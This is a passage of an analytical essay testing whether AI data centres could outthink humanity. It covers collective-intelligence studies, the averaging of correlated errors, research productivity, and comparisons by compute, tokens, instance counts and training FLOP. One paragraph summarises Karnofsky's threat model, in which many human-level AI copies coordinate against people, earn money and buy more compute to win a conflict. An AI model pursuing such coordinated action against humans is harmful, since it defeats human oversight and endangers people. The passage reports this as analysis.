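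Other psychologists disputed the results. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. They also suspected that some groups had hardly tried and so did badly on every task, which would produce correlations between tasks that have nothing to do with intelligence. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support this explanation. Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, almost the opposite of the 2010 paper's conclusion.

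Two meta-analyses in 2021 did not settle the matter. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which Woolley co-wrote, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor, *c*. The way a group collaborated was the best predictor of its collective intelligence, followed by its members' individual skill. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on a separate task across 857 groups, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation. The correlation for members' average IQ was only 0.06, across 366 groups.

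Rowe and colleagues advise against relying on that comparison, although it seems to favour *c*. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably. Woolley and her collaborators reproduced the factor each time they tried, but every independent attempt failed at least in part. Earlier meta-analyses had also found a correlation of 0.28 between group performance and average IQ, far above 0.06.

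Researchers have more recently questioned whether one factor is enough. In *High-performing teams*, a study of 85 university students, two factors described the results better than one. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a single factor only for tasks with a clear correct answer. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) now favour a hierarchy with three factors: collective memory, attention and reasoning.

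Even if *c* were undisputed, we could infer little from it about a civilisation. The groups studied had at most six members, and *c*, like IQ, only gives a ranking, so it can't be used to measure how many times better five people are than one. The studies do give some reason to think that the same people can achieve more or less depending on how they organise themselves.

### One player against thousands

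In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played a single game over the internet against a World Team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and a fifth master advised it. The team played whichever move won the most votes, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

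Yudkowsky (2013) concludes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that numbers helped the World Team, which played far better than its strongest members could have played alone. But its 5,000 brains, with very roughly $10^{18}$ synapses (connections between nerve cells) in total, still lost to one brain with about $10^{14}$. He attributes the loss to how slowly and incompletely people share what they know. The team could not copy one member's understanding of a position into a hundred other heads, have each examine a different continuation, and then merge the results, though software might be able to.

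The game is weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky later added a footnote saying that Kasparov had apparently been reading the World Team's online discussions, while the team could not see his thinking. He also acknowledges that most of the voters were not skilled enough to contribute much. One game is also a poor measure of relative strength, since even when players are equal, one of them loses unless the game is drawn. And Kasparov's skill came from coaches, books and centuries of recorded games, so both sides were drawing on civilisation's knowledge.

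Yudkowsky thinks science has the same problem. In his view, progress was not much faster between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the later period had far more scientists. He writes that "an extra decade seems much more valuable than adding warm bodies". He presents this as an impression and says that the sociology of science is not his field.

The implications for AI depend on what causes the delay. If each discovery has to wait for the one before it, a million AI systems doing research would face the same delay as a million people. If the main causes are poor funding decisions, bureaucracy and older scientists who won't change their minds, AI systems might avoid them. Yudkowsky finds the second explanation more plausible.

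He also warns against adding up brains to measure a civilisation. By his rough count, 7 billion brains perform about $10^{26}$ operations per second, but humanity can direct only far less than that at one scientific problem. People sleep, spend years learning what others already know, and mostly do other work. The mathematician John von Neumann's brain was not visibly much larger than average, so in principle 7 billion brains could do what 7 billion von Neumanns in perfect communication could do. Real civilisation does much less.

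### Averaging many estimates

Crowds can estimate quantities accurately. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton analysed 787 guesses of an ox's weight from a competition at a livestock fair. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, an error of less than 1%.

Averaging works because individual errors partly cancel, but errors that people share do not. Suppose $N$ people estimate the same number. Each person's error has variance $\sigma^2$ (the average squared error, if nobody is biased), and the errors of any two people have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the group's average is then

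$$\frac{1}{N^2}\left[N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets on the left comes from each person's own error, and the second comes from all the pairs of people. As $N$ grows, $(1-\rho)/N$ approaches zero, but $\rho$ does not change.

With $n$ fully independent people, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent people that the crowd is worth:

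$$n = \frac{1}{\rho + (1-\rho)/N}$$

For $\rho = 0.2$, the results are:

| People in the crowd | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 3.57 |
| 100 | 4.81 |
| 8 billion | 5.00 |

When the correlation $\rho$ between people's errors is 0.2, no crowd can be more accurate than $1/\rho = 5$ independent people, and its typical error never falls below about 45% of one person's. If the correlation were 0.01, the limit would be 100 independent people, so finding people with different information can help much more than finding more people. The same limit applies to copies of an AI model whose errors are correlated.

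The formula covers only averages, but much intellectual work is more like solving a riddle, where one person's success is enough and averaging the attempts would be useless. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 5,000 people succeeds is $1 - 0.999^{5000}$, or about 99.3%. Similar training reduces the advantage of a larger group here too, because people who learned the same methods tend to miss the same ideas.

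### More researchers and harder problems

Research combines independent searching with work that has to happen in sequence. The economist Charles Jones described it in 1995 with an equation for the amount of new knowledge produced each year:

$$\dot{A} = \theta L^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

$A$ is existing knowledge, $L$ is the number of researchers, and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\phi$ describes how existing knowledge affects the next discovery. If $\lambda$ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles yearly output, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. This effect is called the *parallelisation penalty*. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a hundred times as many researchers produce only ten times as much.

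Under this penalty, making researchers faster raises output more than increasing their number by the same factor. A group of 1,000 researchers working at ten times normal speed produces $10 \times 1{,}000^{0.5}$, or about 316 units a year, while 10,000 researchers at normal speed produce $10{,}000^{0.5}$, or 100 units, although both groups do the same number of researcher-years of work. Amodei's "country of geniuses" would therefore gain more from running each instance ten times faster than from having ten times as many instances, as long as the work isn't held up by physical experiments.

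In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity by dividing the growth that research produced by the number of researchers, adjusted for their cost. They found that research effort in the United States as a whole had risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Productivity also fell sharply in the crop and medical research they studied.

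These figures don't separate the parallelisation penalty from the growing difficulty of the problems. If $\lambda$ is 1, problems have become 41 times harder, in the sense that the same effort yields a forty-first as much percentage growth. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, 23 times as many researchers provide only 4.8 times as much effective effort, and problems have become about 8.5 times harder. Economists have no agreed estimate of $\lambda$, so they can't say which description is closer. The difference matters for a comparison with AI because harder problems would slow any researcher, while AI systems may duplicate one another's work more or less than people do.

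The result also depends on how one measures progress. Bloom and his co-authors treat a constant percentage growth rate as constant output. By this measure, a 35% annual increase in transistor density is the same progress every year, even though the number of transistors added grows. Counting the added transistors instead would show a much smaller fall in research productivity, or none.

### Population and accumulated knowledge

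Population size has a larger role in research on cultural evolution, which studies how skills and customs change as people learn from one another. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that a society needs enough people both to invent complex skills and to keep them.

In his model, every member of a generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. A typical copy falls short by an amount $\alpha$, but copies vary by an amount $\beta$, and a lucky learner occasionally surpasses the teacher. The average skill changes in each generation by

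$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

where $N$ is the number of people who learn from one another. A larger population is more likely to include an exceptional copy, which everyone can then learn from. Skill stays constant when $N$ equals $e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$, and below that number it declines. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 7, a society needs about 620 people to maintain the skill. If the skill is somewhat harder to copy and the ratio is 9, it needs about 4,550.

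Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. When Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 people living there had about 24 items in their toolkit, while mainland groups had hundreds more. Archaeological finds show that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but later stopped doing both. Henrich argues that Tasmanians lost the more difficult skills because the island had too few people in contact with one another to keep them, not because anyone became less intelligent.

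Dwight Read argued instead that the Tasmanians' tools suited their way of life, and that climate and the risk of food shortages predict the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools better than population does. Krist Vaesen and colleagues wrote in 2016 that people in such societies mostly learn from parents and other relatives and seldom learn from the best practitioner, which the model assumes they do. Henrich and others replied that the relevant number is how many people exchange knowledge, which population counts of ethnic groups measure badly.

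Evidence from elsewhere gives Henrich some support. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing tools in ten societies in Oceania and found more types where populations were larger, from 13 types among 1,100 people on Malekula to 71 types among 275,000 people in Hawaii. In an experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people learned to make arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at keeping the complicated net design. These studies can't establish what caused the events in Tasmania, but they make it likely that group size matters for at least some skills.

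Even in Henrich's model, the benefit grows only with the logarithm of the population $N$, so doubling from 4 to 8 billion people adds exactly as much per generation as doubling from 1,000 to 2,000. But the improvements accumulate, so a society that gains a little each generation can end up with abilities that no member could have developed alone.

### Civilisation as a superintelligence

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, the AI researcher who later created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, argued against an intelligence explosion on the grounds that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. He wrote that a person who grew up without them could do very little. He also argued that people with extremely high IQs rarely solve extremely important problems because circumstances and existing knowledge limit everyone.

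Chollet therefore sees civilisation as the system that already solves problems no individual could. It also improves itself, since scientists build instruments and computers that help later scientists. Yet he judges that scientific progress has remained roughly linear, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. He expects the same of AI. In his view, a machine somewhat smarter than a person would be one more contributor to civilisation and could not take over the whole process by redesigning itself.

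Yudkowsky replied later that year. He agreed that people depend on their surroundings, but pointed out that a chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't become a scientist. He argued that a fairly small difference between brains made it possible to build and use a civilisation, and that another difference of that kind could matter as much. He also thought the history of science was a poor guide to self-improving AI. As he had argued in 2013, people invented agriculture, science and computers but couldn't use the gains to make their own brains larger or faster, while AI might be able to.

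In October 2017, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, had taken three days to surpass the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. It studied no human games, although people had been accumulating knowledge of Go for thousands of years. This shows that a machine can sometimes do without a civilisation's records. But Go has exact rules, and a computer can play millions of games in a few days, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

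Chollet's point about where human ability comes from still holds despite the reply. Matching a physicist who has a library, colleagues and a laboratory is much harder for an AI than matching the same physicist alone.

Language models complicate the comparison because they start with much of what people have already written down. In its first stage of training, a model learns to predict text by an enormous number of authors. It learns to emulate something closer to a civilisation's written record than to one person's mind, which helps explain how it can reproduce more facts than any expert can. Its breadth is partly the achievement of the people who wrote the text, and doesn't show that the model could have made the original discoveries.

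*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. A scientific paper may report the result of an experiment that took months. Its author only had to write down what happened, but predicting the result before reading it requires some understanding of nature. Yudkowsky therefore rejects some people's inference that models rewarded for matching human writing should level off near the best human performance. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, where the reward depends on being right, even if the solution resembles nothing a human has written.

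The written record is also incomplete. Surgeons, instrument makers and laboratory technicians learn partly by watching and practising, and they never write down some of what they know. A comparison based only on written questions leaves out this part of what a civilisation can do.

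## Counting AI computation, copies and words against humanity's

One way to test Altman's claim about data centres is to add up the intellectual capacity inside and outside them and compare the totals. Intellectual capacity has no agreed unit, so anyone who tries this has to count something else, usually arithmetic operations, words or workers. Doubling the number of operations does not necessarily double the capacity.

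The transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026) shows that in New Delhi Altman based the end-2028 date on "our current trajectory" and cited no analysis or calculation. He called the claim "an extraordinary statement to make" and said that "of course we could be wrong". In Washington three weeks later, he returned to the idea while talking about how to measure GDP, again without a calculation, according to Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*.

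### Chips against brains

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of his methods counts signals between nerve cells. A brain has roughly $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and an average nerve cell fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so about $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals cross synapses each second. Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal. Multiplying the two ranges gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s.

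He thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s would be enough to do tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. The requirement could fall outside the range, but he put the chance that it exceeds $10^{21}$ FLOP/s at under 10%.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, expresses the world's AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Its *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. One H100 can perform about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second, so on paper it matches two brains at Carlsmith's central estimate, 200 at the low one, or a fiftieth of a brain at the high one.

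Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Allowing three months between sale and use leaves about 16 million in operation, or $3.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP/s. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. If $B$ is the total for 8 billion brains and $C$ is the total for the chips at the end of 2025, the number of years to parity at that rate is

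$$t = \frac{\ln(B/C)}{\ln 2.6}$$

| FLOP/s per brain | FLOP/s for 8 billion brains | Brains' total divided by chips' total, end of 2025 | Years to parity | Date of parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | $8 \times 10^{22}$ | 2.5 | 1.0 | End of 2026 |
| $10^{15}$ | $8 \times 10^{24}$ | 250 | 5.8 | Autumn 2031 |
| $10^{17}$ | $8 \times 10^{26}$ | 25,000 | 10.6 | Mid-2036 |

At the low estimate of a brain's computation, the chips are reaching the brains' total about now, two years before Altman's date. At the central estimate, they would have only 7% of the brains' total by the end of 2028. For Altman's date to be right on this count, a brain would have to perform about $7 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range but a fourteenth of his central estimate.

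The uncertainty about chips matters much less than the uncertainty about brains. Epoch AI estimates that its database of data centres covered 46% of the world's operating AI capacity in December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Even if all of that uncertainty came from the world total, the highest and lowest totals would differ by a factor of 2.6, or one year's growth, whereas the ends of Carlsmith's range for the brain differ by a factor of 10,000, or nearly ten years' growth. Peak figures also somewhat overstate the computation chips do in practice. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a model of chip performance to real runs and put computing efficiency at 65% of the maximum, which would delay parity by about five months.

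The later dates require growth that may not last. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the computing power a dollar buys has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Spending on chips must therefore have grown by about 70% a year, and it would have to rise to about 20 times its 2025 level for computing power to reach the central estimate in 2031. Electricity is another constraint. Parity at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s takes the equivalent of 4 billion H100s. At 700 watts each, doubled for cooling and other equipment, they would need about 5.6 terawatts, while the world generates about 3.5 on average. So the date also depends on chips that do several times more work per watt.

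Sales of new computing power were growing about sixfold a year in 2023, so growth has already slowed once. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. If total capacity only doubled each year, it would match humanity's at the end of 2033, using the central estimate.

FLOP measure what the hardware could do with suitable software, so none of these dates is a forecast of when AI will be as capable as humanity. If data-centre owners replaced every model with a program from 2015, the chips would perform as many operations per second but do far less useful work. Even among today's chips, the number of operations is a rough guide to useful work. While total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents, which work through tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold,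 partly because newer chips suit that work better in ways the FLOP total doesn't capture.

The brain side of the comparison has the same weakness, since much of what a brain does is seeing, moving and running the body. The data centres also don't contain a single mind that could be compared with humanity. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025.

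### Words against words

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. Companies report how many tokens they handle, so one can compare the models' output with human speech without any theory of the brain.

In 2007, the psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues reported that 396 students wearing recorders spoke an average of about 16,000 words a day each. A 2025 study of about 2,200 people found an average closer to 13,000. At that rate, 8 billion people would speak about 104 trillion words a day, though this estimate is somewhat too high because it includes infants.

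Google said in 2026 that it was handling 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, or about 100 trillion a day. Exponential View, a technology newsletter, estimates 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter for all providers, or about 5 billion per second. Both figures very likely include tokens that the models read as well as those they write. Models read far more than they write, so the comparison with humanity depends a good deal on the ratio assumed. Epoch AI assumes 8 tokens read for every one written in ordinary use, and 25 for every one when an agent works on software, because agents often reread the same files.

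| What is counted | Trillion words per day |
|---|---|
| Speech of 8 billion people | 104 |
| All AI providers, read and written | 324 |
| All AI providers, written only, at 8,000 to 1,000 | 36 |
| All AI providers, written only, at 25,000 to 1,000 | 12 |
| Google, written only, at 8,000 to 1,000 | 9 |

In the spring of 2026, AI systems therefore wrote between an eighth and a third as many words as people spoke. The higher estimate is about 4,500 words a day for each member of the world's population, more than almost anyone writes. Epoch AI found that Google's output and the output of all providers combined had each been growing about tenfold a year. At that pace, AI output would overtake speech between late 2026 and the spring of 2027, well before Altman's date.

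The supply of chips may not allow that pace to continue. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens existing hardware could produce by modelling Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025, running on all the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The model first processes the whole request at once, which mainly requires arithmetic. It then generates its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips must fetch the model's parameters and a record of the conversation from memory, so memory speed limits how fast the model can generate text.

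The estimated capacity was 20 billion written tokens per second for short requests and 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens. That is between a third and twelve times the number of words humans speak per day. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size, much more slowly than demand. Even if AI output grew only 3.4-fold a year, it would pass human speech by early 2028.

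The word count is the measure most favourable to Altman and the one least related to intellectual capacity. A search summary that nobody reads adds as much to the total as a new proof of the same length. The long drafts that some models write before they answer also count, and a wordier model scores higher than a concise one. A fair comparison would have to discount human small talk too. If large models become scarce and expensive, as Epoch AI expects, many users will switch to smaller ones, which produce more tokens with the same chips. The count could then rise while the average quality of the words falls.

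### Copies against workers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of a human-level AI could run at once. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so he argued that a company that had just trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. For example, if training takes $10^{30}$ FLOP and a copy needs $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, one copy uses about $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP in a year, so the computation used for training could run about 320 million copies for a year.

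Several hundred million is only 5–10% of the world's working-age population, as Karnofsky noted. "All of us combined" in his title refers to a conflict. He argued that that many human-level AIs, if they worked together against people, could win without being superintelligent, partly because they could earn money and buy more computers. His number therefore doesn't support a claim that AI would outthink humanity as a whole. He also assumed human-level ability, which is the hard part of any such claim.

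Epoch AI's figures for Blackwell chips, 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second, allow a similar count for existing hardware. At 35 tokens per second, the minimum that Epoch AI assumes users will accept, those chips could run 14 million to 570 million instances at once. To turn instances into workers, one also has to decide how much of a person's week an instance covers. An instance can run for all 168 hours, which is 4.2 times a 40-hour week. It also writes about 1,600 words a minute, roughly ten times as fast as people speak.

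| How instances are converted into workers | Long requests | Short requests |
|---|---|---|
| One instance counts as one worker | 14 million | 570 million |
| Adjusted for hours | 60 million | 2.4 billion |
| Adjusted for hours and speed | 600 million | 24 billion |

The same chips thus supply either as many workers as a small country has or several times the world's 3.6 billion. The table doesn't measure whether an instance can do a worker's job, so an AI that could do only a tenth of the tasks in a job would still count as a full worker.

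In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought project how quickly such a population might grow. They estimate that the computing power available for running models rises about 2.5-fold a year, and that running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year. For example, a million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost \$20 when OpenAI released it in late 2022, and by March 2025 a million tokens from a better model cost about \$0.04. Multiplying 2.5 by ten gives an "AI population" that grows 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

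Altman claimed even faster savings in Washington, where he said that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about 1,000-fold between o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and GPT-5.4. He was unsure of the interval but put it at 16 months, which works out to about 180-fold a year. Savings on this scale could bring his date closer than the chip count implies. But he offered the figure as a striking example, and savings on selected hard problems may be much larger than the average.

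The population's growth rate matters as much as its starting size. At 25-fold a year, 14 million instances at the end of 2025 would become 8 billion in about two years. At the 3.4-fold rate that Epoch AI projects for a model of fixed size, this would take more than five years. Altman's date falls between the two. The 25-fold rate applies only if each year's smaller models can do the same work as the larger ones they replace, and benchmark scores are only partial evidence that they can.

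MacAskill and Moorhouse use the word "population", but they measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would be needed to make the same contribution. A model that can't do research therefore adds nothing to the total, however many copies run. Their 25-fold growth figure applies from the point at which AI research effort equals that of people, so it can't be used to predict when that point will come. They think the figure may be too low after that, because developers could use the extra computing power to run fewer but smarter models. They point out that human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and education, yet the best in some fields are hundreds of times more productive than their peers.

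Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind extend a similar calculation to a decade. They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms, and round the product, 11.25, down to 10. Ten years at that rate would raise effective compute $10^{10}$-fold, so for every AI instance that can run today there could be 10 billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

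Only part of this increase would come from hardware. Before rounding, the first two factors multiply to about 550,000 over ten years, and more efficient algorithms contribute another factor of about 59,000. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed AI workload would still fall at least fourfold a year if spending stopped growing. That is a millionfold fall over the decade, 10,000 times less than the headline number. A workload that costs \$1 billion now would then cost just under \$1,000.

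They present the decade as a hypothetical and say that each factor is uncertain. More advanced models might need much more computation per instance, and companies might spend the new capacity on research or simulations instead of more copies. The $10^{10}$ is also a ratio of AI to earlier AI, so using it to compare AI with humanity requires deciding how one present-day instance compares with a person. Multiplying the 14 million instances above by $10^{10}$ would give 18 million copies for every person alive.

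### Fast copies or many copies

A data centre can use its chips to run a few instances quickly or many slowly, so a headcount without a speed is incomplete. Epoch AI's calculation for one rack of 72 Blackwell chips shows the trade. Its simplified form assumes requests of 8,000 tokens and ignores delays between chips. When $B$ users share the rack, the time in milliseconds for each of them to receive 1,000 tokens is about

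$$t = \max(1.5B,\; 869 + 0.5B)$$

The first term is the time needed for arithmetic. The second is the time needed to move data, including 869 milliseconds to fetch the model's weights, which all users share.

| Users sharing the rack | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,140 | 11,400 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 8,700 | 77 | 667,000 |

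Up to about 870 users, extra users cost the others little, and the rack's total output rises almost in proportion. Beyond that point the arithmetic is the limit, and ten times as many users each get a tenth of the speed. (Real speeds are much lower than these, because of delays that the simplified form leaves out.)

By instance count, the last row has ten times as much AI as the row above it, but the row above is probably better for research. With the parallelisation penalty from Jones's equation, and $\lambda = 0.5$ as before, 870 fast instances would produce about three times as much as 8,700 slow ones. The two would do equally well on thousands of unrelated requests, where no instance has to wait for another's result.

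### Copies that fail together

Copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, so counting each as a separate contributor can overstate what they add together. Their correlated errors limit how much averaging their answers can improve accuracy. If the copies also receive the same input and always choose their most likely answer, a million of them give the same answer as one. Developers usually add some randomness, which makes the answers differ, though often not by much.

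*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models that picked at random among the three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. The more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Mixing models from several providers therefore helps less than one might hope, and may help even less as models improve.

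Models show a similar lack of variety in open-ended work. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers called time a river or a weaver, and river was the more common. If 1,250 people had answered, they would surely have produced more ideas, although most of those ideas might have been worse.

Repeated attempts help when a computer can check the answers. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues gave a coding model a set of real software faults to repair. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each, counting a fault as fixed if any attempt succeeded. The other 44% remained unfixed, whereas practically all the faults would have been fixed if every attempt at every fault had had an independent 15.9% chance of success. On problems without an automatic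 check, the system had to choose among its own answers by majority vote or with a scoring model, and the gains levelled off after a few hundred attempts.

These experiments used models that are one to two years old, and newer ones may vary their approaches more. Copies can also work on different parts of a job with different information, as people in a company do. Their errors then matter less because they are no longer answering the same question. A population of 570 million instances could do as much as 570 million workers if each had a separate small task, but it might do no better than a few hundred workers on one hard problem that the model tends to get wrong.

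## Training compute since GPT-4

A company can use the same chips to run more copies of a model or to train a larger one. Training compute is the most natural unit for the claim that a model is "orders of magnitude more powerful than GPT-4", and companies have in fact multiplied it. But it measures what went into the model, not how much more the model can do.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised this kind of counting in June 2024 with *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He divided progress into raw compute, algorithmic efficiency and what he called "unhobbling". Algorithmic efficiency means reaching the same performance with less computation. Unhobbling means removing obstacles that keep a trained model from using its abilities, for example by letting it reason step by step or giving it tools.

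Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, raw training compute grew roughly 3,000- to 10,000-fold, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms added the equivalent of another one or two orders of magnitude. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expected another jump of that size by the end of 2027. Compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and he forecast that together they would add 3 to 6 orders of magnitude after GPT-4, with a best guess of about 5. If that guess is right and GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading company could train an equally capable model in about a minute by the end of 2027.

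Aschenbrenner left unhobbling out of the sum because it can't be measured in the same unit as the other two, but he had evidence that it mattered. On a set of tasks from METR, the untuned GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time, the released version 20%, and a version with better tuning and software around it nearly 40%. All three came from the same original training run, so counting that run's FLOP would not distinguish them.

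The school comparison is the weakest part of the method, as Aschenbrenner partly conceded when he called such comparisons "difficult and flawed". The count measures how much the inputs grew, but the school grades come from his impression of the outputs, so the arithmetic does not show that five more orders of magnitude would produce an equally large step.

For *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a member of the Effective Altruism Forum had Anthropic's Claude check Leopold Aschenbrenner's predictions against evidence up to March 2026. Claude judged that investment and algorithmic efficiency were ahead of the forecast and that benchmark results were about as he expected. Revenue was behind, at \$60 billion a year compared with the \$100 billion he had predicted for mid-2026, which was still three months away. His prediction of AGI by 2027 remained open. An AI system grading forecasts about AI from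 web searches is not the most reliable judge, and the verdict on algorithmic efficiency depends on which estimate one accepts.

### Raw compute

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. In a July 2026 summary, it listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. It estimated that run at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is 25 times as much as GPT-4, or 1.4 orders of magnitude more.

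Outsiders can estimate such figures in two ways. If they know the size of the model and the amount of text, they can use

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. If they know the hardware instead, they multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the fraction of that speed the run achieved, and the time it took.

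Companies rarely publish the information needed to calculate training compute. Epoch AI bases its figure for Grok 4 largely on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague. It lists GPT-4.5 at $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP but marks the figure as low-precision. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, Epoch AI inferred the compute from benchmark scores, so that estimate can't be used as evidence that compute produces high scores.

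GPT-5 would have needed roughly $10^{27}$ FLOP to continue the hundredfold increases in training compute between earlier GPT generations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* It probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this was because OpenAI was short of time and could gain more from *post-training*, in which developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to follow instructions and solve problems. If the figure for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5's final run used at most about three times as much compute as GPT-4's, so by raw compute it was less than one order of magnitude "more powerful".

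Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips to 1.7 million. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about \$5 billion in 2024 to a projected \$9 billion in 2025. Much of this went on experiments, which compute figures for the final training run don't include.

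Training compute for frontier language models has grown faster since 2020 than it did between GPT-4 and Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would multiply it by 280 over three and a half years. It is unknown whether any 2026 model used 280 times as much compute as GPT-4. As of October 2026, there were informal guesses but no published estimates for that year's closed models.

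OpenAI has disclosed some facts about GPT-6 Astra's hardware. It was the company's largest training run, with more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips used for most AI training) at its site in Texas, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. They were Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each with a peak of about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s at the precision commonly used for training. If the run took 90 days and achieved 40% of the peak, the total is

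$$100{,}000 \times 2.5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} \approx 8 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

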